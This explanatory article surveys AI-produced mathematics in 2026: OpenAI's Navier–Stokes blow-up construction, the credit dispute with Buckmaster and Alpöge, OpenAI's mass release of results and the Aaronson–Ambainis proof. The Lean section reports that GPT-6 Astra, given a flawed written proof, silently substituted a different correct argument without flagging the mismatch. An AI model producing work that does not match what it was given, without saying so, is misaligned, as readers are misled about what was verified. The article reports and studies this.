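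Each layer also needs a small change to the outside force, and these changes have to add up to something smooth. Suppose layer k has a wavelength of about 10^−k and adds a term of size 1000^−k to the force. The terms shrink quickly, but each derivative multiplies term k by about 10^k, so by the third derivative every term has a size of about 1 and the sum no longer converges. For the force to be smooth, the terms must shrink faster than any power of the wavelength.

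By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up, but their proof used a force too rough to meet Clay's conditions. According to the subtitle of Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (June 2026), new results challenged AI's promise in this area and suggested "a more human path forward".

### How OpenAI's flow blows up

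The flow in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* blows up at a single point at time 1. Its core is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and rotates faster as it gets closer, like a skater pulling in their arms. It then flows out up and down along the axis, making room for more. Friction carries some of the rotation back outwards, but the inflow replaces it.

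The core keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks. If τ is the time left until the blow-up, the core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h) and its greatest speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. If h = 1/200, then whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks by a factor of 10 and the height by 9.8, while the speed grows by a factor of 10.2. The energy of the core falls by a factor of about 9.3, so it tends to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. The stretching is extremely slow, although OpenAI compares the elongated vortex to spaghetti. For any h in this range, the remaining time has to shrink by a factor of more than 10^100 for the core to become ten times as slender.

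The core very nearly satisfies the equations by itself. But in the ring-shaped zone where it meets the calmer fluid outside, the residual becomes infinite as the blow-up approaches, so no smooth force can equal it.

The construction therefore adds ripples in this zone so that the fluid's own motion supplies the missing force. The velocities in a ripple average out to zero around the ring, but the momentum it carries does not. The fluid that a ripple moves outwards is rotating slightly faster than average, and the fluid it moves inwards slightly slower, so both movements transfer rotation outwards. Vertical momentum travels the same way. Two families of ripples carry the two kinds of momentum in different proportions, and the right mixture cancels the infinite part of the residual.

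An exponentially small outside force starts each ripple. Layers of fluid at different radii move at different speeds, and this shear makes the ripple grow exponentially. The shear also winds the ripple ever more tightly, which shortens its wavelength. Friction acts more strongly on short wavelengths, so the ripple eventually dies away. Finer and shorter-lived ripples replace it as the blow-up approaches.

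A series of further corrections removes the remaining errors. Beyond the ring, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly at greater distances, and stays smooth throughout, so the construction can fade the flow out to zero. The final residual is smooth through time 1 and serves as the outside force.

In OpenAI's proof, as in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade, a large flow amplifies fine ripples that are very weak at first. The ripples in their cascade have little effect on the larger flow, but the vortex in OpenAI's proof depends on how the ripples affect it.

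### The agents and the cost

OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company had been training it since 28 August. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Copies of the model worked as agents in groups. They exchanged messages within their group, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

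OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that they can. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. The staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work.

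The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as the two Claude sessions on the zeta function in August. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

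People chose the problems, noticed which one was promising and decided when the groups should share their ideas. According to OpenAI, though, the ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents' own intermediate results.

### The Lean proof and the written proof

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI published the formal proof alongside the written one, which is about 165 pages long. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean had not checked the written proof.

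Their explanation starts with how autoformalisation usually works. An AI system receives a theorem, already stated correctly in Lean, and a written proof to use as a guide. It writes a formal proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process compares the formal proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

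In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the written argument was sound.

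They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, including one in an estimate for the ripples. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean files needs m + 5. Both arguments add up an infinite series over the points of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like 1/r³ in the paper and 1/r⁴ in Lean, where r is the distance from the centre. Both series converge, so the mismatch doesn't point to an error, but Lean has confirmed only the weaker bound.

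The paper and the Lean files also differ in the last step of the proof. Proving statement C requires exhibiting a flow that blows up and ruling out a second flow with the same force and initial velocity that stays smooth. The paper rules out the second flow by showing that it would have to be identical to the first until the blow-up. Part of this argument bounds a quantity involving the difference in pressure between the two flows. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference in velocity, whereas the Lean files use a different method to prove a bound that also uses how sharply that difference varies in space.

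Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. A smooth force can make a Navier–Stokes flow blow up, even if the 165-page paper contains mistakes. That conclusion depends on the formal statement of the theorem, which people have to compare with Clay's. The code doesn't guarantee that each lemma and calculation in the paper is correct. A mathematician who wants to use one elsewhere has to check it, as in any other paper, or find a version that Lean has accepted.

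They also prove that faithful translation is extremely hard in general, because it requires resolving ambiguities in the text, which no algorithm can do for every possible text. This worst-case result doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a particular paper with its Lean files, as they did. GPT-6 Astra found each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, though checking them by hand was slow.

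The gap matters because mathematicians want a proof to explain a result as well as establish it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* gives this reason for requiring a proof, which should provide "not only certitude, but also understanding". Lean has supplied the certainty, but readers still need the written proof to understand why the flow blows up.

### Buckmaster and Alpöge's parallel work

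Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal, with no agreement between their employers. The collaborators set out to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method from rough forces to smooth ones. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, running Codex mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They brought in GPT-6 Astra only later, to write up and audit their arguments. Buckmaster paid his group's bills for the tools, including a large one from OpenAI, from his research funds.

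Progress was slow for most of a year, then very fast. On 15 August they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, a two-dimensional model of a fluid driven by differences in density. They already had the same result for a fluid seeping through a porous material. The proofs passed verification in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they spent the following weeks trying to understand and rewrite it.

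They published earlier than planned, late on 7 September, because they had learned that OpenAI was about to announce its own result. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". He also mentioned a result on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker friction, but held it back because Lean had not finished checking it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

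That night, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) judged in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the method was very likely to extend to the Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster were therefore close to proving statement C when OpenAI's agents proved it.

### The dispute over credit

The two sides largely agree on the order of events:

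| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Lean accepts Alpöge and Buckmaster's Euler proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins to train its new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean proof and speaks to Buckmaster twice |
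| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Buckmaster says he wrote on 3 September because Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. On the calls three days later, OpenAI told him that its model had simply been given the problem statement. He says he learned later in the conversation that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried many approaches and used an enormous amount of computing power. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else who was approaching the problem through a smooth outside force, and he didn't think a model would find that method within days from the problem statement alone.

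He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. By his account, OpenAI answered that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. He says OpenAI then proposed that it publish a day after him, or that he write up the Navier–Stokes result himself, without Alpöge, and credit OpenAI's model. He declined both. When he said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

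OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It says it contacted them because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement and let them see its prompts. OpenAI dates this contact to 6 September, after it had finished the Lean proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI had already asked to meet on 4 September, a day before the agents succeeded.

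OpenAI has a good answer about its choice of route. Statements C and D are part of Clay's official description, and the company gave all four versions to its agents, so nobody needed a tip to try the forced version. The proof also works differently from the cascade. But OpenAI concedes that the rumour prompted the effort, and it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. No public evidence settles whether it did. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

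Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a separate claim to credit. Riehl (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's paper and found that the original did not cite them. OpenAI replaced it the same day with a version one page longer. Fefferman, who was thrilled that the problem was solved, called the two men the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster believes that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

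### Blow-up without an outside force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, both in unbounded space and in a periodic box. This closes the loophole and shows that statements A and B are false. It also implies C and D, since a force of zero is smooth.

Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes one of the routes experts had expected, which is closer to the computer-assisted approach and doesn't follow the cascade. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern, each time smaller and faster by a fixed factor. A theoretical argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. Similarly, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, so 2 must have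 an exact square root between 1.41 and 1.42, although nobody can write out all its digits.

This works only if the errors in the computation are kept within known bounds. The standard technique is interval arithmetic, which Buckmaster had lectured on in July, according to an abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon. The computer stores each number as a pair of bounds instead of rounding it. For example, it records √2 as lying between 1.414 and 1.415. Squaring those bounds gives 1.999396 and 2.002225, and the true value, 2, is certain to lie between them.

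The release was incomplete. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 79-page paper and about 600,000 lines of Lean. The formal proof assumes that a particular approximate flow exists, but Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet published the file that describes this flow or their interval-arithmetic check. They had published only a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Once the file is published, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since November, but not to check the numbers. On the day after the announcement, outsiders could therefore check the step from the approximate flow to the blow-up, but not the approximate flow itself.

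The paper was also rough. Buckmaster wrote that "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting", and called the text unpolished and heavily dependent on language models. Tao found the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thought it needed more work to become a properly written proof. The pair's companion paper with Matei Coiculescu, which proves that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without a force, was more polished. OpenAI's agents had proved the same result in September, but Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote their proof for people to read.

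## OpenAI's mass release of results and the Millennium problems still open

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results in one day. They came from the same unreleased model, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Two months earlier, the company had published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Finding those ten took about $2,000 of computing in total, according to OpenAI's figures in thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

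### What OpenAI released in October

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports, and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, one per problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results, probably because some problems have more than one. The release has two different proofs of the same theorem about the zeta function, for example. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the release down as it stood on 10 October:

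| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems with a result | 372 of about 4,000 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% of the 372 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

The model therefore solved about 234 problems completely, or 6% of those it tried. Ninety of the 372 are on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though AI systems drew up that list.

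Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI has published the prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing, including failures, for every problem on which it got a result.

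Outsiders had checked little of this when it appeared. Where there was a Lean proof, someone still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had done so for the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has proposed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. In November he noted that nobody had yet applied them to many of the results (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

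Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

### Two of the strongest results

Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal. One of them, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a sliver at each edge of the region where they might lie, and the slivers got thinner with height. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no non-trivial zero has a real part below 1/8.

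The estimate for the number of primes up to x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For a 100-digit x, about the first twelve digits of the estimate are certain to be right, whereas the older theorems guaranteed no fixed fraction of the digits. The proof is 199 pages long and took more than the standard three hours. It has a Lean version with a nine-line statement, and an outsider has repeated the check. The paper describes its contribution modestly, as making two existing methods of comparison work together, but the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used two results from the release when he proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

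Another result settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The same question about solutions in fractions remained open.

Some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. The equation y² = x³ − 2 has both a whole-number solution, x = 3, y = 5 (since 25 = 27 − 2), and a fractional one, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

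The obvious plan is to reduce the old question, about whole numbers, to the new one, about fractions. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any equation has a solution in fractions. To use it on a whole-number equation, we would add equations that force each unknown to be whole, then give the algorithm the combined system. No algorithm can decide the whole-number question, so this one could not exist.

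This needs a way to express "x is whole" through equations in fractions. For "x is not negative" there is one:

x = a² + b² + c² + d²

has a solution in fractions exactly when x is zero or more. Nobody had found anything similar for "x is whole", and a conjecture of Barry Mazur's implies that it doesn't exist. The model's proof avoids the difficulty by never defining the whole numbers at all.

The argument is 62 pages long, but it also depends on two other new papers from the release, one of them about elliptic curves. Nobody had confirmed either paper when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mathematician who wants to rely on the theorem has to check all three papers, and the October withdrawals show how an error in one paper can invalidate others.

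### P versus NP

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November left four Millennium problems open. One of them, P versus NP, concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

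Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total. Checking one selection only requires adding its numbers, but a list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ selections to try. The problem is as hard as any in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP.

A faster method has been known since 1974. It splits the list in half, writes down all the sums from each half, sorts them and looks for two, one from each half, that make the total. For n numbers this takes around 2^(n/2) steps. The October release includes an algorithm that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, the first improvement to the exponent in half a century. With 100 numbers, that is 2⁴⁹ steps instead of 2⁵⁰, or half as many, ignoring smaller factors. Showing that the problem is in P would require an algorithm whose number of steps grows polynomially with n, not exponentially.

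Later that month OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, another problem in NP, which asks whether n true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions with three alternatives each. It states that for some number c above 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP could be true even if the hypothesis is false. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but for n = 10,000 it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than n² or n³.

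Both results are faster algorithms. Proving P ≠ NP means ruling out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, and theorists have shown that some natural approaches can't work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined computers with a box attached that instantly answers questions of a certain kind. They showed that P equals NP with some boxes but not with others. Many standard arguments about computers would still hold with any box attached, so they can't settle the question.

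In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier. Most proofs that a task is hard for a restricted type of circuit rely on an easily tested property that hard tasks have. A proof like this for general circuits would also provide a way to break widely used cryptographic methods, so anyone who believes those methods are secure should expect such proofs to fail. The October release includes several new proofs that tasks are hard, but they apply to restricted models, such as circuits with only three layers.

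### The mass gap

The Yang–Mills problem has two halves, and OpenAI's model proved the first in October. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced the theory in a 1954 paper. In a 2019 conversation that DoNews recounts, Yang recalled that their equations seemed to require particles with charge and no mass, which nobody had seen. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar equations earlier, but this difficulty kept him from publishing them. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful.

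Physicists now use theories of this type to describe the force that holds protons and neutrons together. Gluons, which carry this force, have no mass of their own. Yet *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) explains that most of the mass of the human body comes from the motion and interaction energy of quarks and gluons, and only a little from the masses of the quarks themselves. The mass gap is the claim that in the quantum theory without quarks, every particle has at least some fixed positive mass. If this is right, the massless particles that troubled Pauli never appear on their own.

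To calculate anything, physicists replace space and time with a grid of points and then make the grid finer. Nobody had proved that this leads to a consistent theory in four dimensions until OpenAI's model did so with a formal proof in Lean. The announcement also covered the theory with quarks and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

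OpenAI handed the material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written Clay's official description of the problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) first compared the Lean definitions with the standard ones. They found the theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded on 25 November that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

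They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Critics objected that the committee was holding back the proofs while it reviewed them. On the same day, the committee released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed.

Existence is mainly a question about very short distances, where the force becomes weak and approximations work well. Those approximations fail at the long distances that determine the gap, because the force there is strong. Computer simulations clearly show a gap. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a gap exists on a coarse grid, but their argument fails as the grid gets finer. Electromagnetism has closely related equations but no gap, because particles of light are massless. A proof of the gap therefore has to use the fact that gluons, unlike particles of light, act on each other.

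### The Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture is the hardest of the four to state in plain terms. Polynomial equations in complex numbers define a shape, which may have many dimensions and many kinds of hole. Topologists describe the holes using closed surfaces, of various dimensions, that lie inside the shape and can't shrink to nothing. Some of these surfaces are themselves defined by more polynomial equations. William Hodge found a test, based on calculus, that all surfaces defined this way pass. He conjectured that anything that passes is topologically equivalent to a combination of such surfaces with fractions as coefficients.

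Solomon Lefschetz had proved the easiest case in 1924, for surfaces with one dimension fewer than the shape. His result is enough to settle the conjecture for shapes of up to three complex dimensions, so the open cases start at four.

OpenAI has published partial results, but one of them seems to have been among the three papers withdrawn in October. It concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. These classes pass Hodge's test for reasons that seem unrelated to polynomial equations, and in 1977 André Weil suggested looking among them for a counterexample. In 2025 Eyal Markman proved the conjecture for Weil classes on four-dimensional abelian varieties. The withdrawn paper would have added to the evidence in higher dimensions.

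The main obstacle is that Hodge's test gives only a yes or no. After a yes, someone still has to find the equations, and no general method produces them. The conjecture would also be false if it required whole-number coefficients or covered some similar shapes that polynomials don't define, so any proof must rely on both the fractions and the polynomials.

### Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, and the race for high rank

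The equation y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve, and its second solution above comes from its first. The tangent to the curve at (3, 5) has slope 27/10 and meets the curve again at x = (27/10)² − 6 = 129/100. Drawing more tangents and lines through known points gives infinitely many solutions in fractions. Every such solution on this curve comes from (3, 5), so the curve has rank 1. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions, in addition to a finite set of solutions that generate only each other. A curve of rank 0 has only that finite set.

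No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer tried to infer the rank from something easier to compute than exact solutions. They took a prime p and counted the pairs x and y, each from 0 to p − 1, for which both sides of the curve's equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. For y² = x³ − 2 and p = 5, five of the 25 pairs work. The typical number is about p, but curves of high rank tend to have slightly more. The counts for all primes together define a function much like the zeta function. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured that the multiplicity of this function's zero at 1 equals the rank.

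Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin proved in the 1980s that this is true whenever the multiplicity is 0 or 1. Other theorems, called converses, use information about the solutions to draw conclusions about the function. OpenAI's October release includes a new converse that uses the prime 2, for curves such as y² = x³ − x, where the cubic has roots that are fractions. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two papers, including the one that proves this converse.

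The older method builds one solution from the function. If the multiplicity is 2 or more, this solution generates only finitely many others, so it doesn't help determine the rank. Nobody knows how to construct two independent solutions from the function in general, so there has been almost no progress on the conjecture for higher ranks.

Curves of very high rank are extremely rare. Mathematicians raised the record from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude then took only days to beat it, according to Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. Its curve of rank at least 30 appeared online on 20 August 2026 (Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, *curve #273*), and a curve of rank at least 31 followed three days later (*curve #302*).

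The current record rank is at least 32. Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* credits it to Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li, who also had help from AI. The two main coefficients of the equation have 71 and 106 digits. The page lists 32 independent solutions, which anyone can check by computer. The rank is given as "at least" 32 because these solutions don't rule out a 33rd independent one.

All three new records used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts with a family of curves designed to each have many independent solutions. A program then counts each curve's solutions modulo many primes, keeps the curves with unusually high counts, and searches those for extra solutions. The technique suits AI agents because they can improve the code, run it on huge numbers of curves, and verify any success immediately.

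Quanta Magazine's headline presented the race as a demonstration of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches found better curves but no new way to look for them, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can be arbitrarily large. More records may not help answer that question, because a heuristic argument by Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, and the new curves could all be among those exceptions.

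## The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

On 6 November 2026, two weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture dates from a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He and Andris Ambainis then showed that, if true, it rules out one kind of quantum speedup. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that some experts and graduate students built research programmes around it, including some who barely cared about quantum computing.

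### Counting reads

The conjecture comes from a simple way of comparing computers, which is to count how many times they read the input and ignore all other computation. The input is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, which the algorithm can't see at the start and reads one bit at a time. To decide whether the string contains a 1, an ordinary computer may have to read all n bits. A quantum computer can spread a single read over many positions, and Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs only about √n reads, or about a thousand for a million bits.

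Other quantum algorithms need exponentially fewer reads than any ordinary algorithm for the same problem. One is the core of Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, which finds the interval at which a string repeats. But it requires a guarantee that the string repeats, and almost no strings do.

In 1998 Robert Beals and four colleagues showed that the saving can't be exponential if a quantum algorithm gives a reliable yes or no on every possible string. Their result didn't cover algorithms that are reliable on most strings but not all.

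### Influence and the conjecture

Aaronson and Ambainis turned this remaining case into a question about polynomials. Beals and his colleagues had proved that after T reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the string. Each read raises the degree of the computer's amplitudes by at most one, and squaring the amplitudes to get probabilities doubles the degree.

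The influence of a variable measures how much the polynomial's value depends on it. To calculate it, flip the variable, square the change in the value, and average over all inputs. Take

p(x, y, z) = x/2 + yz/2,

which has degree 2 and stays between 0 and 1. Flipping x always changes p by 1/2, so x has influence 1/4. Flipping y changes p by 1/2 when z is 1 and not at all when z is 0, so y has influence 1/8. The same goes for z.

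The conjecture is that if a polynomial has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies enough from input to input, at least one variable has a large influence. Precisely, there is a constant C such that, for every polynomial p of degree d, if 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 on all inputs of 0s and 1s and the variance of p is at least ε, then some variable has influence at least (ε/d)^C.

The number of variables, n, doesn't appear in this bound, so the influence can't be spread ever more thinly over more and more variables. Two examples show why the conditions are necessary:

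- The majority function is 1 if more than half of an odd number of bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is always 1/4, but the influence of each bit shrinks like 1/√n. It isn't a counterexample, because its degree is n.
- The polynomial (x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2)/√n has degree 1 and variance 1/4, but each variable has an influence of only 1/n. It isn't a counterexample either, because its values go far outside the range from 0 to 1.

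*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves the conjecture with C = 7. Mathematicians had already proved it for polynomials whose only values are 0 and 1, but a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is often in between. For bounded polynomials in general, the best earlier bounds shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

### What the theorem means for quantum computers

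An ordinary computer can use influential variables to imitate a quantum one. It works out the polynomial without reading any input bits, then reads the most influential bit and substitutes its value. It repeats this with the polynomial that remains. Once that polynomial is nearly constant, its average is a good estimate of the quantum computer's probability of answering yes. In the example above, the computer reads x first. If x is 0, then yz/2 remains, so it reads y. If y is also 0, the value is 0 whatever z is, and the computer can stop.

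At the start of the procedure, the influences of all the variables add up to at most 2T. On average, each read lowers this total by the influence of the bit it reads. In the example, reading x lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4. The theorem guarantees that each bit read has at least a certain influence, which limits the number of reads.

Turturean shows that (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) reads are enough to estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings. If T is 10 and both ε and δ are 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴ reads, so this isn't a practical way to replace a quantum computer. But the bound grows only polynomially with T. Doubling T multiplies it by 256, whereas if the gap were exponential, doubling T would roughly square the number of ordinary reads. On a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer therefore can't save exponentially many reads on most strings, only on those with some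 rare pattern, as in Shor's algorithm.

Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only a speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, and simulations of physics and chemistry generally don't depend on reading strings in this way. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had shown in 2022 that exponential savings on random strings are possible when the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no.

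### The idea of the proof

The main tool is the fractional certificate. Given a string of bits and a yes-or-no question about it, a fractional certificate assigns each bit a weight so that any set of flips that changes the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The certificate's size is the sum of all the weights. Under the majority function, for example, the answer for a string of n 1s changes only if at least half of the bits flip. A weight of 2/n on each bit is therefore enough, which gives a size of 2 for any n.

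The proof rests on an inequality for yes-or-no questions:

largest influence ≥ 4 × Y × N.

Here Y is the sum of 1/cost over the strings with the answer yes, divided by the total number of strings, and N is the same for the answer no. If the question is whether two bits are both 1, the string 11 has a certificate of cost 2 and the other three strings have certificates of cost 1. So Y is 1/8 and N is 3/4. The inequality then guarantees an influence of at least 3/8, and the true value is 1/2.

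To apply this to a polynomial p, one picks a threshold t and asks whether p is above t. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had shown that a bounded polynomial of degree d has certificates, in a slightly more general sense, of size at most a constant times d². Dividing the weights in these certificates by the distance between p and t gives certificates for whether p is above t. The new certificates are very large for strings where p is close to t, but this is acceptable because the inequality averages over all strings.

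Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023. Their version needed an inequality that accounted for the certificates on only one side, and Turturean gives a counterexample to it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) that a two-sided inequality with worst-case costs was already known, so the new part is the averaging.

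Proving the inequality requires a suitable permutation of the yes strings. The permutation moves each yes string to a yes string, with no two moving to the same one, and each bit may stay unchanged in only a limited number of these moves. The limit is the number of yes strings that become no strings when that bit alone flips, and it is proportional to the bit's influence. For the question "is at least one of two bits 1?", the yes strings are 01, 10 and 11, and the limit is 1 for both bits. Moving 01 to 10, 10 to 11, and 11 to 01 meets the limit, because each bit stays unchanged only once.

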